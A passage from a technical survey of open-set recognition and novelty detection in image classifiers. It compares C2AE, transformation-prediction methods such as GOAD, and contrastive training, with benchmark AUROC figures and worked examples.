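In the third stage, the encoder processes the new image once and the decoder runs k times, once for each class label. If the smallest of the k reconstruction errors is below the threshold, the detector accepts the image and returns the classifier's prediction. Otherwise it reports an unknown class. The detector doesn't use the label with the smallest error to name the class, so it can accept an image because the decoder reconstructs it well under the label "bird" and still return the classifier's prediction, "airplane".

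The main drawback is slower testing, because the method decodes each image once for every known class. An image requires 20 decodings with 20 known classes and would require 1,000 with the thousand classes of ImageNet. Oza and Patel acknowledged this drawback.

### Openness and the results reported in 2019

Open-set researchers often describe the difficulty of a test by its openness:

O = 1 − √(2N_train / (N_test + N_target))

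N_train is the number of classes in training, N_test is the number of classes in the test, and N_target is the number the network must recognise. With six known and four unknown classes, N_train and N_target are both 6 and N_test is 10, so openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 13.4%. With no unknown classes, it would be zero. The hardest standard test uses TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, which gives an openness of 57.4%.

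Oza and Patel averaged the AUROC over five random choices of known classes. On CIFAR-10, C2AE scored 89.5% and the softmax baseline (MSP) 67.7%. On TinyImageNet the scores were 74.8% and 57.7%. Softmax already scored 97.8% on MNIST, which left little room for improvement, and C2AE scored 98.9%.

AUROC does not depend on any particular threshold, so Oza and Patel tested the threshold separately on photographs of faces. Twelve people with more than 50 photographs each served as the known classes. The researchers added up to 5,705 unknown people, which raised openness to 93%, and measured performance by the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. They started with a plain classifier and added the parts of C2AE one at a time:

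- The classifier alone, which rejected images with a top probability below 0.5, did worst.
- A decoder trained only with the match loss did better, but its performance fell quickly as openness increased.
- Adding the non-match loss kept performance fairly stable.
- Fitting the tails with extreme value theory gave a further improvement over a threshold taken from the raw errors.
- Setting pᵤ to half the openness gave a marginal gain over a fixed value of 0.5.

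The benefit of the non-match loss is less certain than this sequence suggests, because the threshold rule changed at the same step. Without that loss, the researchers had no non-match errors, so they set the threshold at 95% of the largest training error. Some of the improvement may come from replacing this crude rule. Setting pᵤ from openness is also impractical outside a benchmark, since a developer doesn't know how many unknown classes will appear, but the ablation suggests that this choice has little effect on performance.

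### What a better-trained classifier scores

Oza and Patel copied the softmax figures from a 2018 paper by Neal and colleagues, who had set up this series of tests. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) checked the 2018 paper's public code and found that its models had trained for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. They trained the same small network for 600 epochs, with stronger image augmentation and a better learning-rate schedule. They also tried the largest logit as a detection score instead of the largest softmax probability.

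The table gives AUROC in percent. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown ones from CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Softmax, copied figure | C2AE | Softmax, retrained | Largest logit, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 92.2 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
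| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 74.8 | 82.7 | 83.0 |

The retrained softmax score matches or beats C2AE on every dataset except MNIST, and the largest logit beats C2AE on all six. Neither score needs a decoder. The two papers may have used different random sets of known classes, but this is unlikely to explain an eight-point difference on TinyImageNet.

Vaze and colleagues also showed where the improvement on TinyImageNet came from. Training for 100 epochs with basic settings raised the softmax score's AUROC to 68.9%. With 200 epochs, a smoother learning-rate schedule and the largest logit as the score, the AUROC reached 74.8%, the same as C2AE's. Stronger augmentation and 600 epochs raised it to 78.2%. Increasing the learning rate gradually at the start of training and adding label smoothing, which makes the training targets less extreme, raised it to 83.0%.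 Over these changes, accuracy on the known classes rose from 64.3% to 84.2%.

The correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones was 0.95 across three methods and the standard datasets. On ImageNet, with many kinds of network, it was 0.88 for unknown classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant classes. Vaze and colleagues linked this correlation to the length of the feature vector. Training lengthens the features of images that the network classifies confidently, because longer features lower the loss. Images that are hard to classify keep shorter features, and so do many images from unknown classes. The largest logit preserves this difference in length, while softmax removes much of it.

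The comparison undermines the evidence for C2AE's large gains but does not show that reconstruction is useless. Vaze and colleagues gave the same improved training to two other open-set methods. Neal and colleagues' method generates images resembling the known classes and trains on them as an extra "unknown" class. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.9% to 87.2%, still below that of the retrained softmax score. ARPL+CS was among the best methods of the time, and with better training its average was within 0.03 points of the average for the largest-logit score. Vaze and colleagues did not retrain C2AE, so it is unknown whether its decoder would add anything to a stronger encoder.

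A good classifier was also worse at detecting changes unrelated to class. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, using the largest logit as the score distinguished CIFAR-10 images from known images with an AUROC of 77.7%, but Gaussian noise with only 73.5%. Vaze and colleagues took this as evidence that recognising new classes and detecting every kind of distribution shift may require different solutions.

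Their experiments also cast doubt on openness as a measure of difficulty, because it counts classes but ignores how similar they are. On ImageNet, increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points, while choosing unknown classes closer in meaning to the known ones lowered it by five to six points. They proposed the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which grades unknown classes by similarity and includes sets of bird species, car models and aircraft types. In these sets it is clear what separates one class from another. This is unclear when a network is trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats, because a poodle is a new class if the classes are breeds but not if they are dogs and cats.

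### Conflicting figures for C2AE

*Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) reports C2AE scores of only 71.1% on CIFAR-10 and 58.1% on TinyImageNet, barely above the softmax figures that Oza and Patel had copied. On CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the C2AE scores it reports are slightly below softmax. Vaze and colleagues list C2AE's original scores, which are much higher.

The lower figures may come from *Generative-Discriminative Feature Representations for Open-Set Recognition* (Perera, Morariu and colleagues, 2020), which Patel also co-wrote. It claimed state-of-the-art results on three datasets, yet Vaze and colleagues list its method at no more than 83.1% on CIFAR-10 and 64.7% on TinyImageNet. If those datasets were among the three, the claim makes sense only if C2AE scored lower than Oza and Patel had reported. It is unclear why the scores differ, but the difference makes the 22-point gain on CIFAR-10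 hard to rely on, even apart from the weak baseline.

### A version for acoustic scenes

The idea did better in an independent test on sound. In *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification*, Kwiatkowska, Kalinowski and colleagues (2020) used ten-second recordings from ten known kinds of place, such as a metro or a tram, and tried to reject recordings from other places. They converted each recording into a spectrogram, which shows how loud each pitch is over time, and processed it much like an image.

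They changed C2AE by giving the auto-encoder its own encoder, so it could work alongside any classifier. They also trained it to output zeros, which they described as silence, when given a wrong label, because they expected a constant target to make training more stable than a random example from another class. They weighted the two losses 0.8 and 0.2. They set the threshold by hand rather than with extreme value theory, which they judged from Oza and Patel's results to have added little.

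They also decoded each recording only once, under the class the classifier predicted. This avoids running the decoder k times, and it changes what happens when the classifier confuses two known classes. Suppose it labels a metro recording "tram". The original method would get a small error under "metro", accept the recording and return the wrong label. The adapted method computes only the error under "tram", which is large, and reports an unknown class. Both answers are wrong, though a false report of an unknown class may do less harm than a confident wrong label.

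The adapted method had an AUROC of 85.5%, compared with 68.7% for the softmax score and 71.1% for OpenMax, which uses extreme value theory to add an "unknown" class to the classifier's output. At the chosen threshold, it correctly classified 60.2% of recordings from known places and rejected 70.4% of those from unknown places. With a softmax threshold of 0.6, the figures were 55.3% and 56.5%. Training the classifier on some examples of unknown places made little difference.

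All three methods used the same trained classifier, so a better classifier can't explain the gain, as it could for the original C2AE results. But that classifier was small and only 71.5% accurate on the known places, and Vaze and colleagues' findings suggest that such low accuracy would weaken its softmax score. A more accurate classifier might have reduced the gain. The auto-encoder was also about 20 times larger than the classifier.

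### Later uses of reconstruction

C2AE's decoder has to rebuild an image from features that the encoder learned only for classification. CROSR, a similar method, keeps one set of features for classification and another for reconstruction. Salehi and colleagues explain that its designers thought classification features lose too much information to separate known from unknown images.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes other successors that use class information differently, by training the features of each class to follow a Gaussian distribution. The Mahalanobis detector had only assumed that they did. One of these successors, CGDL, flags an image if its features are improbable under the Gaussians or if the network reconstructs it badly. Vaze and colleagues list a version of CGDL at 95.3% on CIFAR-10, which is higher than their own largest-logit score, and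 at 77.0% on TinyImageNet, which is lower. That version used a different network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussians.

*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) cites C2AE, but its detector is unsupervised. The detector looks for new classes in streams of tabular data by estimating the density of an auto-encoder's reconstruction errors, and was evaluated on nearly 2,000 streams.

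Perera and colleagues instead gave the classifier the reconstruction as extra input. The classifier learns to assign a high probability to a class only when the image fits that class and agrees with its reconstruction. They also trained the network to predict which geometric transformation they had applied to the image, so that it would learn more informative features than the class labels alone required.

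## Recognising which transformation was applied

The Mahalanobis detector and C2AE both start from a classifier trained on class labels. When the images have no labels, or all belong to one class, a developer can instead train a network to recognise rotations or other transformations, then flag the images it does badly on.

### Deep SVDD, the earlier one-class method

In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced Deep SVDD, which gathers the training features around a fixed centre c by minimising

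(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

Here φ(xᵢ) is the feature vector of image i, n is the number of images, and the second term keeps the weights Wₗ of each layer small. The detection score is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖², and a higher score indicates a more novel image. To map varied images of dogs close to c, the network has to extract the features they share, and an image without those features should land farther away.

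The method tends to collapse partly because the network's layers have biases. A layer with weights W and bias b computes σ(Wz + b) from its input z, where σ is a fixed function. If W is zero, the output is σ(b) for every image, and later layers can turn this constant into c. Ruff and colleagues therefore removed the biases. They also fixed c before training, because a movable centre would let the network set every weight to zero and place c at the resulting output. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) instead proposed regularisation against collapse.

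### Seventy-two versions of each image

Rotation is only one of the changes that a network can learn to recognise. In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) combined four kinds of change:

- a horizontal flip or none (2 options)
- a vertical shift by a quarter of the image's height, up or down, or none (3 options)
- a horizontal shift by a quarter of its width, left or right, or none (3 options)
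- a rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees (4 options)

This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 transformations, one of which leaves the image unchanged. A reflection of the image fills the pixels that a shift leaves empty. One CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so the developer gets 360,000 images, each labeled with a transformation from 0 to 71. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy loss to predict the label.

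For a new image x, the developer applies all k transformations and runs the classifier on each result. Let y(Tᵢ(x)) be the k softmax probabilities for the image after transformation i. A simple score averages the probabilities of the correct answers:

(1/k) Σᵢ [y(Tᵢ(x))]ᵢ

Golan and El-Yaniv's main score instead compares the whole list of probabilities with what is usual for the training class. The network may regularly confuse two transformations of familiar images, in which case a low probability for the correct one isn't a sign of novelty. For each transformation, they fitted a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to one, to the network's outputs on the training images. Its parameters αᵢ₁ to αᵢₖ describe the typical output after transformation i. The score is the log-likelihood of the new image's outputs, summed over the transformations.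 Without terms that are the same for every image, this is

n(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (αᵢⱼ − 1) log [y(Tᵢ(x))]ⱼ

Adding the log-likelihoods treats the k outputs as independent, which Golan and El-Yaniv acknowledged is typically wrong.

Suppose the only transformations are a flip and no change, and the familiar objects are nearly symmetric. The network's usual output is then close to (0.5, 0.5), and the fitted Dirichlet parameters might be (5, 5). An output of (0.5, 0.5) contributes 4 ln 0.5 + 4 ln 0.5 = −5.5 to the score, while (0.95, 0.05) contributes −12.2. The unexpectedly confident output therefore looks more novel under the Dirichlet score, although it would look more familiar under the simple score if the prediction was correct.

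Golan and El-Yaniv described the simple score as only slightly worse than the Dirichlet score. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, reported a much larger difference. Without the Dirichlet step, the AUROC fell from 86.0% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.5% to 79.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing.

### Why the task teaches shape and pose

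A network needs to know where a dog's head and legs usually are to recognise that a photograph of one is upside down. The fur's texture gives little help because it looks much the same either way up. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a zebra, whose stripes may be enough to identify it but don't reveal whether the picture is upside down. Similarly, to recognise that an image has been shifted, the network needs to know where the object usually sits in the frame.

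Golan and El-Yaniv tested this intuition on handwritten digits, using only two transformations at a time:

| Familiar digit | Novel digit | Transformations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | none, horizontal flip | 64.6% |
| 3 | 8 | none, horizontal flip | 95.7% |
| 8 | 3 | none, shift by 7 pixels | 91.9% |

An 8 looks nearly the same when mirrored, so the network trained on 8s had little to learn from the flip. The network trained on 3s did well with the same pair of transformations because a mirrored 3 looks different. Replacing the flip with a shift solved the problem for the 8s.

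A developer can check in advance whether the network recognises which transformation was applied to held-out familiar images. But detection also depends on the network doing worse on novel images, and the developer has none to test it on.

In another test, Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network on transformed 3s and gradually altered a picture of a 0 to raise its score. After 200 steps, the 0 resembled a 3. Pictures of a 3 hardly changed under the same procedure, so the network had learned what the familiar digit looks like as well as how to recognise the transformations. They also tried blurring, sharpening and changing the brightness curve, which made detection worse. They suspected that such changes remove features the network needs, whereas flips and rotations keep the spatial information.

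### Separate predictions for rotation and shift

Hendrycks and colleagues used the same rotations and shifts but didn't ask the network to recognise flips. That leaves 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Instead of one output for each combination, their network has three output layers, which predict the rotation, the vertical shift and the horizontal shift. The score adds up the probabilities of the correct answers:

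s(x) = Σ [p_rot(r) + p_vert(v) + p_horiz(h)], summed over all rotations r, vertical shifts v and horizontal shifts h

The network computes each set of probabilities from the image transformed by that particular r, v and h. Familiar images tend to have higher sums. The maximum is 36 × 3 = 108.

Separate outputs let a partly correct answer add to the score. If the network always recognises the rotation and the vertical shift but assigns a third of the probability to each horizontal shift, it scores 36 × (1 + 1 + ⅓) = 84, or 78% of the maximum. A network with a single 36-way output and the same uncertainty would assign the right combination a probability of only 33%.

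On one-class CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 83.3% for rotation prediction alone. They listed Golan and El-Yaniv's method at 82.3%, well below the 86.0% that Golan and El-Yaniv reported. The lower figure is close to what Bergman and Hoshen found without the Dirichlet step, so Hendrycks and colleagues probably used the simple score. Their improvement over the full method is about four points rather than eight.

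They also compared their method with Outlier Exposure, which trains a supervised detector on a large, varied collection of images from outside the familiar class. That detector reached an AUROC of 87.3%. Adding the outlier images to transformation prediction raised its AUROC to 95.6%, better than either method alone.

On larger photographs from 30 ImageNet classes, again with one familiar class at a time, rotation prediction alone reached an AUROC of only 65.3%. Predicting image shifts as well raised this to 77.9%. Adding self-attention, which helps a network compare distant parts of an image, and a further task of recognising whether the image had been resized raised it to 85.7%.

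The rotation task can also help when class labels are available. Hendrycks and colleagues added a rotation output to a CIFAR-10 classifier and combined its rotation score with the classifier's confidence. The average AUROC over eight OOD datasets was 96.2%, compared with 91.4% for MSP. Much of the improvement came from far-OOD images, such as textures, where the AUROC rose from 87.9% to 97.4%. On CIFAR-100, which is near OOD, it rose from 87.2% to 90.9%, but FPR95 barely changed (45.9% to 44.9%).

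### The classifier's output is unconstrained on novel images

Bergman and Hoshen identified a flaw in using these probabilities as a novelty score. Let Xⱼ be the set of images that result from applying transformation j to familiar images. Since the training data contain every transformation equally often, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the classifier tries to learn:

P(j | T(x, m)) = P(T(x, m) ∈ Xⱼ) / Σᵢ P(T(x, m) ∈ Xᵢ)

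Here T(x, m) is image x after transformation m. If x is familiar, the transformed image belongs to at least one of the sets and the ratio is well defined. If x is novel, every probability on the right should be zero, and the ratio is 0/0. The softmax layer still outputs probabilities that sum to one, but training has not determined them, so the network may identify the transformations of a novel image correctly and with high confidence. Researchers have observed in experiments that networks tend to have low confidence on novel images, but the loss does not enforce this.

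Outlier Exposure addresses this by training the network to give each of the M transformations a probability of 1/M on outlier images. But it needs a suitable set of outliers, and Bergman and Hoshen considered this requirement unrealistic for many kinds of data, especially tables.

### GOAD: one centre per transformation

Bergman and Hoshen's own remedy, GOAD, measures distances in feature space, as Deep SVDD does, but has a separate centre for each transformation. The centre is the average feature vector of the N training images after that transformation:

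cₘ = (1/N) Σᵢ f(T(xᵢ, m))

The encoder f learns from a triplet loss, which compares an image's distance to its own centre with its distance to the nearest other centre:

L = Σ max(‖f(T(xᵢ, m)) − cₘ‖² + s − minⱼ≠ₘ ‖f(T(xᵢ, m)) − cⱼ‖², 0), summed over images i and transformations m

The loss for a transformed image is zero once its squared distance to its own centre is smaller than its squared distance to any other centre by at least the margin s. If the encoder mapped everything to one point, all the distances would be zero and each image would have a loss of s, so this collapsed solution is no longer optimal. Bergman and Hoshen also added a cross-entropy loss to stabilise training.

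The distances then give the probability of each transformation:

P(j | T(x, m)) = exp(−‖f(T(x, m)) − cⱼ‖²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖f(T(x, m)) − cᵢ‖²)

This formula alone doesn't remove the flaw, because it depends only on the differences between the squared distances. GOAD therefore adds a small constant ε to each exponential:

P̃(j | T(x, m)) = [exp(−‖f(T(x, m)) − cⱼ‖²) + ε] / [Σᵢ exp(−‖f(T(x, m)) − cᵢ‖²) + Mε]

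The novelty score is −Σₘ log P̃(m | T(x, m)), so an image scores as more novel when the correct transformations have low probabilities.

In an example with four transformations, one transformed version of a familiar image has a squared distance of 0.1 to the right centre and 3 to each of the other three. The probability of the right transformation is e^(−0.1) / (e^(−0.1) + 3e^(−3)) = 0.86. A remote image has squared distances of 100 to the right centre and 103 to each of the others. Without ε, its probability is 1 / (1 + 3e^(−3)) = 0.87, slightly higher than the familiar image's. With ε set to one in a million, the remote image's exponentials are negligible by comparison and its probability falls to about 0.25, while the familiar image's stays at 0.86.

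If the distances are the same for all four transformations, the familiar image's total novelty score is 0.61. The remote image's total is 0.56 without ε and 5.5 with it. This value of ε starts to dominate at a squared distance of about 14, where exp(−14) is roughly one in a million.

The correction works only if novel images land far from the centres. The triplet loss uses only familiar images, so it doesn't guarantee this, and the encoder can still place a novel image close to the right centres. GOAD therefore depends on how its encoder handles unfamiliar images, just as the original method depended on how its classifier handled them.

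GOAD can also use random affine transformations, which multiply the input by a random matrix and add a constant. This extends the method to tabular data. Bergman and Hoshen argued that the randomness makes attacks harder.

### A rerun on one shared architecture

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) later tested several of these methods in *CSI*, using an 18-layer ResNet for all of them. The table shows each method's average AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10, as first reported and in their rerun.

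| Method | Earlier figure | Shared ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% | not rerun |
| Golan and El-Yaniv, without the Dirichlet step | 81.6% | not rerun |
| Golan and El-Yaniv, with the Dirichlet step | 86.0% | not rerun |
| GOAD | 88.2% | 85.1% |
| Rotation prediction | 83.3% | 88.4% |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 90.1% | 89.8% |

All the transformation-based methods beat Deep SVDD by a margin too large for a change of network to explain easily. GOAD's advantage over the others is less secure. Using the same network design as Golan and El-Yaniv, Bergman and Hoshen found that GOAD scored 6.6 points higher than the earlier method without its Dirichlet step. They considered this the fair comparison because GOAD doesn't use that step either. GOAD's gain over the full method was only 2.2 points. In the rerun, GOAD lost 3.1 points, while plain rotation prediction gained 5.1 and overtook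 it. The choice of network and training settings can therefore matter as much as the claimed improvement.

The rerun doesn't prove that distances are worse than softmax probabilities, because GOAD and rotation prediction also differ in their transformations and losses. Tack and colleagues ran both as baselines for their own method, so they may not have found GOAD's best settings. A cleaner test would change only the formula for the probabilities.

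If ε works as intended, GOAD should do especially well on inputs very unlike the training data, but the rerun doesn't show this. Tack and colleagues also trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes without labels and tested on house numbers and CIFAR-100. GOAD had AUROCs of 96.3% on house numbers and 77.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.6% and 79.0% for rotation prediction.

Better evidence supports Bergman and Hoshen's view that the transformation classifier's output makes a poor score. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, trained a network to predict rotations and compared two scores from it. The rotation probabilities gave an AUROC of 86.8% on one-class CIFAR-10. Kernel density estimation, which rates an image as familiar if many training images have similar features, gave 89.3%.

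### When orientation carries no information

Rotation prediction fails if familiar images look the same at every angle. A close-up of gravel has no right way up, so the network can do no better than give each of the four rotations a probability of 25%. If novel images get the same probabilities, the score can't separate them from familiar ones. Tack and colleagues pointed out this problem for datasets of textures and fabrics, and found that adding noise suited such images better.

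A varied class can be difficult even when each object in it has a clear orientation. Golan and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups of classes. It reached 93.8% when trees were the familiar group and 92.1% for people, but only 59.1% for household electrical devices and 58.0% for non-insect invertebrates. They attributed the poor results to the diversity within these groups.

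The method can also fail when novel images are as easy to orient as familiar ones. Sohn and colleagues used photographs of faces without glasses as the familiar data and faces with glasses as the novel data. A network can tell whether a face is upright with or without glasses, and the rotation probabilities gave an AUROC of 51.4%, close to chance. Kernel density estimation on the same network's features reached 77.4%, so the features contained information about the glasses that the rotation probabilities did not reflect.

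## Contrastive training and the scores read from it

A network trained to recognise rotations learns what the familiar images have in common, such as an upright pose. Contrastive training instead teaches a network to tell each image apart from all the others. This produces an encoder, which becomes a detector only once the developer chooses how to turn its features into a score.

### Two views of each image

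*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a training method that needs no class labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies, or views, of each image in a batch by cropping and resizing the image at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. These changes are aligned augmentations, meaning the network learns to treat both views as the same instance.

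The encoder f turns each view into features. A small extra network, the projection head g, then turns the features into a shorter vector z = g(f(x)), and the loss compares these vectors by cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. After training, the developer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

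The choice of augmentations determines what the network has to learn. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour alone. Distorting the colours prevents this. Chen and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, no single augmentation produced good features, even when the network could match the views almost perfectly.

To test what information the projection head discards, researchers added rotation and noise to the augmentations, then trained small classifiers to detect those changes. A classifier identified the rotation correctly 67.6% of the time from the encoder's features, but only 25.6% of the time from the projection head's output, where chance is 25%. Accuracy at telling clean images from noisy ones fell from 99.5% to 59.6%, where chance is 50%. A detector that uses the projection head's output may therefore miss changes that the encoder's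 features still record.

### The loss for one query

A batch of N images produces 2N views. Each view takes a turn as the query. Its positive is the other view of the same image, and the remaining 2(N − 1) views are its negatives. The loss for a query z with positive z⁺ is

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every view in the batch except the query. The loss is the cross-entropy for picking the positive out of all the other views. The temperature τ has the same role as in ODIN, where it divides the logits.

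Suppose the query is a crop from a photograph of a dog. Its positive has a similarity of 0.9, a crop of a different dog has 0.5, and a crop of a truck has 0. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are e^1.8 = 6.05, e^1 = 2.72 and e^0 = 1. The positive gets a probability of 6.05/9.77 = 0.62, and the loss is 0.48. If the encoder collapsed and mapped every image to the same point, all three similarities would be 1 and the loss would rise to log 3 = 1.10, so minimizing the loss discourages collapse.

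A lower temperature makes the loss concentrate on the most similar negatives. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share of the sum. It pushes the other dog away 2.7 times as hard as the truck when τ = 0.5, and 148 times as hard when τ = 0.1.

Dividing by the vectors' lengths also matters. Chen and colleagues found that without this step, the network matched more views correctly (92% compared with 88%), but a simple classifier trained on its features was less accurate on ImageNet (57% compared with 64%).

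### Using class labels

The loss pushes the two dogs apart because it has no labels. Supervised contrastive learning, which Khosla and colleagues proposed in 2020, treats all views of the same class as positives. For a query i with a set P of positives, the loss is

ℓᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₚ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) gives it in this form, with the average outside the logarithm. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, put the average inside:

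ℓᵢ = −log [ (1/|P|) Σₚ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₚ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

The two forms train the network differently. In the example with τ = 0.5, the second dog is now a positive and only the truck is a negative. The first form gives a loss of 0.88 and the second 0.80. More importantly, the first form pulls the second dog closer because it is the less similar positive, while the second form pulls hardest on the crop, which already has a similarity of 0.9. The first form should therefore pull a varied class together more tightly.

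### Why telling images apart might help

A classifier trained with cross-entropy needs only the features that separate the known classes, so it may miss those that identify OOD inputs. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues illustrated this risk in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) with two classes of points in a plane. The first coordinate was enough to separate the classes, so training did not require the classifier to use the second, which marked the OOD points. A detector using the classifier's features had an AUROC of 67%. Contrastive training required the network to distinguish individual points, so its features kept both coordinates, and the AUROC was 100%.

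For images, they trained in two stages. The first used the contrastive loss alone for many epochs. The second, which was shorter, used the sum L_con + λL_class, where L_class is the cross-entropy loss with label smoothing and λ sets its weight. They then fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and scored an image by its highest log-density:

s(x) = maxₖ [ −dₖ(x) − log((2π)ⁿ det Sₖ) ]

Here n is the number of features and dₖ(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class k. Each class has its own covariance Sₖ, whereas Lee and colleagues used one for all classes. The second term corrects for differences in spread between classes. The detector uses only one layer and does not perturb the input, so it needs no OOD examples for tuning.

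The ablation gives AUROC in percent, with the ID dataset named first:

| Training | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.9 | 81.1 | 96.7 |
| with label smoothing | 74.1 | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| with contrastive training | 72.1 | 90.9 | 98.8 |
| with both | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |

Label smoothing alone helped about as much as contrastive training alone. Adding contrastive training to label smoothing improved results by a further 4.2 points on the first pair, 2.1 on the second and 0.3 on the third. Winkens and colleagues suggested that label smoothing makes each class's features cluster more tightly, so that a Gaussian fits them better.

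Their 78.3% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which they described as a new record, was 1.2 points above the plain softmax baseline in their comparison (77.1%). Ren and colleagues later measured 80.1% for softmax on the same pair with a different network. On the second pair, Outlier Exposure did slightly better (93.3%), though it trains on OOD images.

To see where the gains came from, the researchers measured how near each OOD image was to the known classes. They trained five classifiers on the known and unknown classes together, averaged the probability they assigned to the known classes, and took the logarithm. An average probability of 1% gives about −4.6. Contrastive training helped most on images that scored above −5, where it raised AUROC by 18 points. It still failed on some of the nearest classes. The training classes included automobiles and trucks, and the network misclassified many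 pickup trucks and buses as known.

### Features spread over a sphere

Dividing a vector by its length places it on a sphere. The contrastive loss pushes the vectors of different images apart on this sphere, even if the images all belong to one class. Sohn and colleagues argued that this conflicts with one-class detection, where a method such as Deep SVDD is designed to place normal images close together.

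Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of negatives grows without limit, the part of the loss that pushes images apart is minimized by spreading them evenly over the sphere, which leaves no region empty. If twelve normal images lie evenly around a circle, for example, a novel image is at most 15 degrees from the nearest one. New normal images are no closer on average than novel ones, so the detector can't use distance to tell them apart.

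Sohn and colleagues checked this on one-class CIFAR-10. Larger batches, which contain more negatives, spread the projection head's outputs more evenly. A detector that used these outputs was only slightly better than chance. One that used the encoder's features did much better, and it worked best with batches of 32 images. By contrast, researchers who use SimCLR for ordinary classification had recommended batches of thousands. Batches below 16 spread the outputs less evenly, but the network learned less that was useful.

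The objection therefore applies to the projection head's output and much less to the features that detectors normally use. With those features, plain contrastive training reached 89.0% on one-class CIFAR-10, and rotation prediction with a projection head reached 91.3%. On the faces with and without glasses, contrastive features did better, scoring 84.6% against 69.5% for the rotation features, as one would expect if telling faces apart requires more detail than telling which way up they are. Sohn and colleagues raised the contrastive score on CIFAR-10 to 92.5% by using rotated copies as additional negatives.

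Contrastive training also tolerated impure data. In one test, up to 10% of the unlabeled training images came from outside the normal class. When the researchers then fitted the final detector to as few as 50 clean images, the outliers helped, because the encoder had learned to tell them from normal images.

### Choosing a score

The same features can support several scores, each of which makes its own assumption about where familiar images lie.

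**Nearest-neighbour similarity** is the highest cosine similarity between the new image and any training image. It relies on a familiar image pointing in nearly the same direction as at least one training image, but requires no assumption about the shape of a class. However, a single odd training image can make similar novel images look familiar. For example, if a collection of dog photographs includes one of a truck by mistake, the detector will tend to accept trucks.

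**The distance to the k-th neighbour** guards against this. With k = 10, one stray truck no longer matters, because an image must be close to ten training images to count as familiar. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 sim(u, v), so ranking images by distance or by similarity gives the same order. The score assumes that familiar images lie where training images are dense. If k is larger than the number of images in a rare but legitimate group, the detector will flag that group.

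**Mahalanobis distance** assumes that the features form one or more ellipsoidal clusters, each described by a mean and covariance, and it needs enough images to estimate them. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and Winkens and colleagues used 6,144 features. With fewer images than features, a plain covariance estimate for a single class has no inverse, so the developer must regularise it.

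**The feature norm**, or length ‖z‖, assumes that unfamiliar images produce shorter vectors. It may seem odd that length should be informative, since cosine similarity ignores it. The explanation lies in how training changes the vector. The gradient of the similarity with respect to u is

∇ᵤ sim(u, v) = [ v/‖v‖ − sim(u, v) · u/‖u‖ ] / ‖u‖

The gradient of the cosine similarity with respect to u is perpendicular to u, so a step along it lengthens u, whether the step moves u closer to v or farther from it. For example, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. The gradient is (0, 0.8), and adding half of it to u gives (1, 0.4). This raises the similarity to 0.85 and the length of u from 1 to 1.08.

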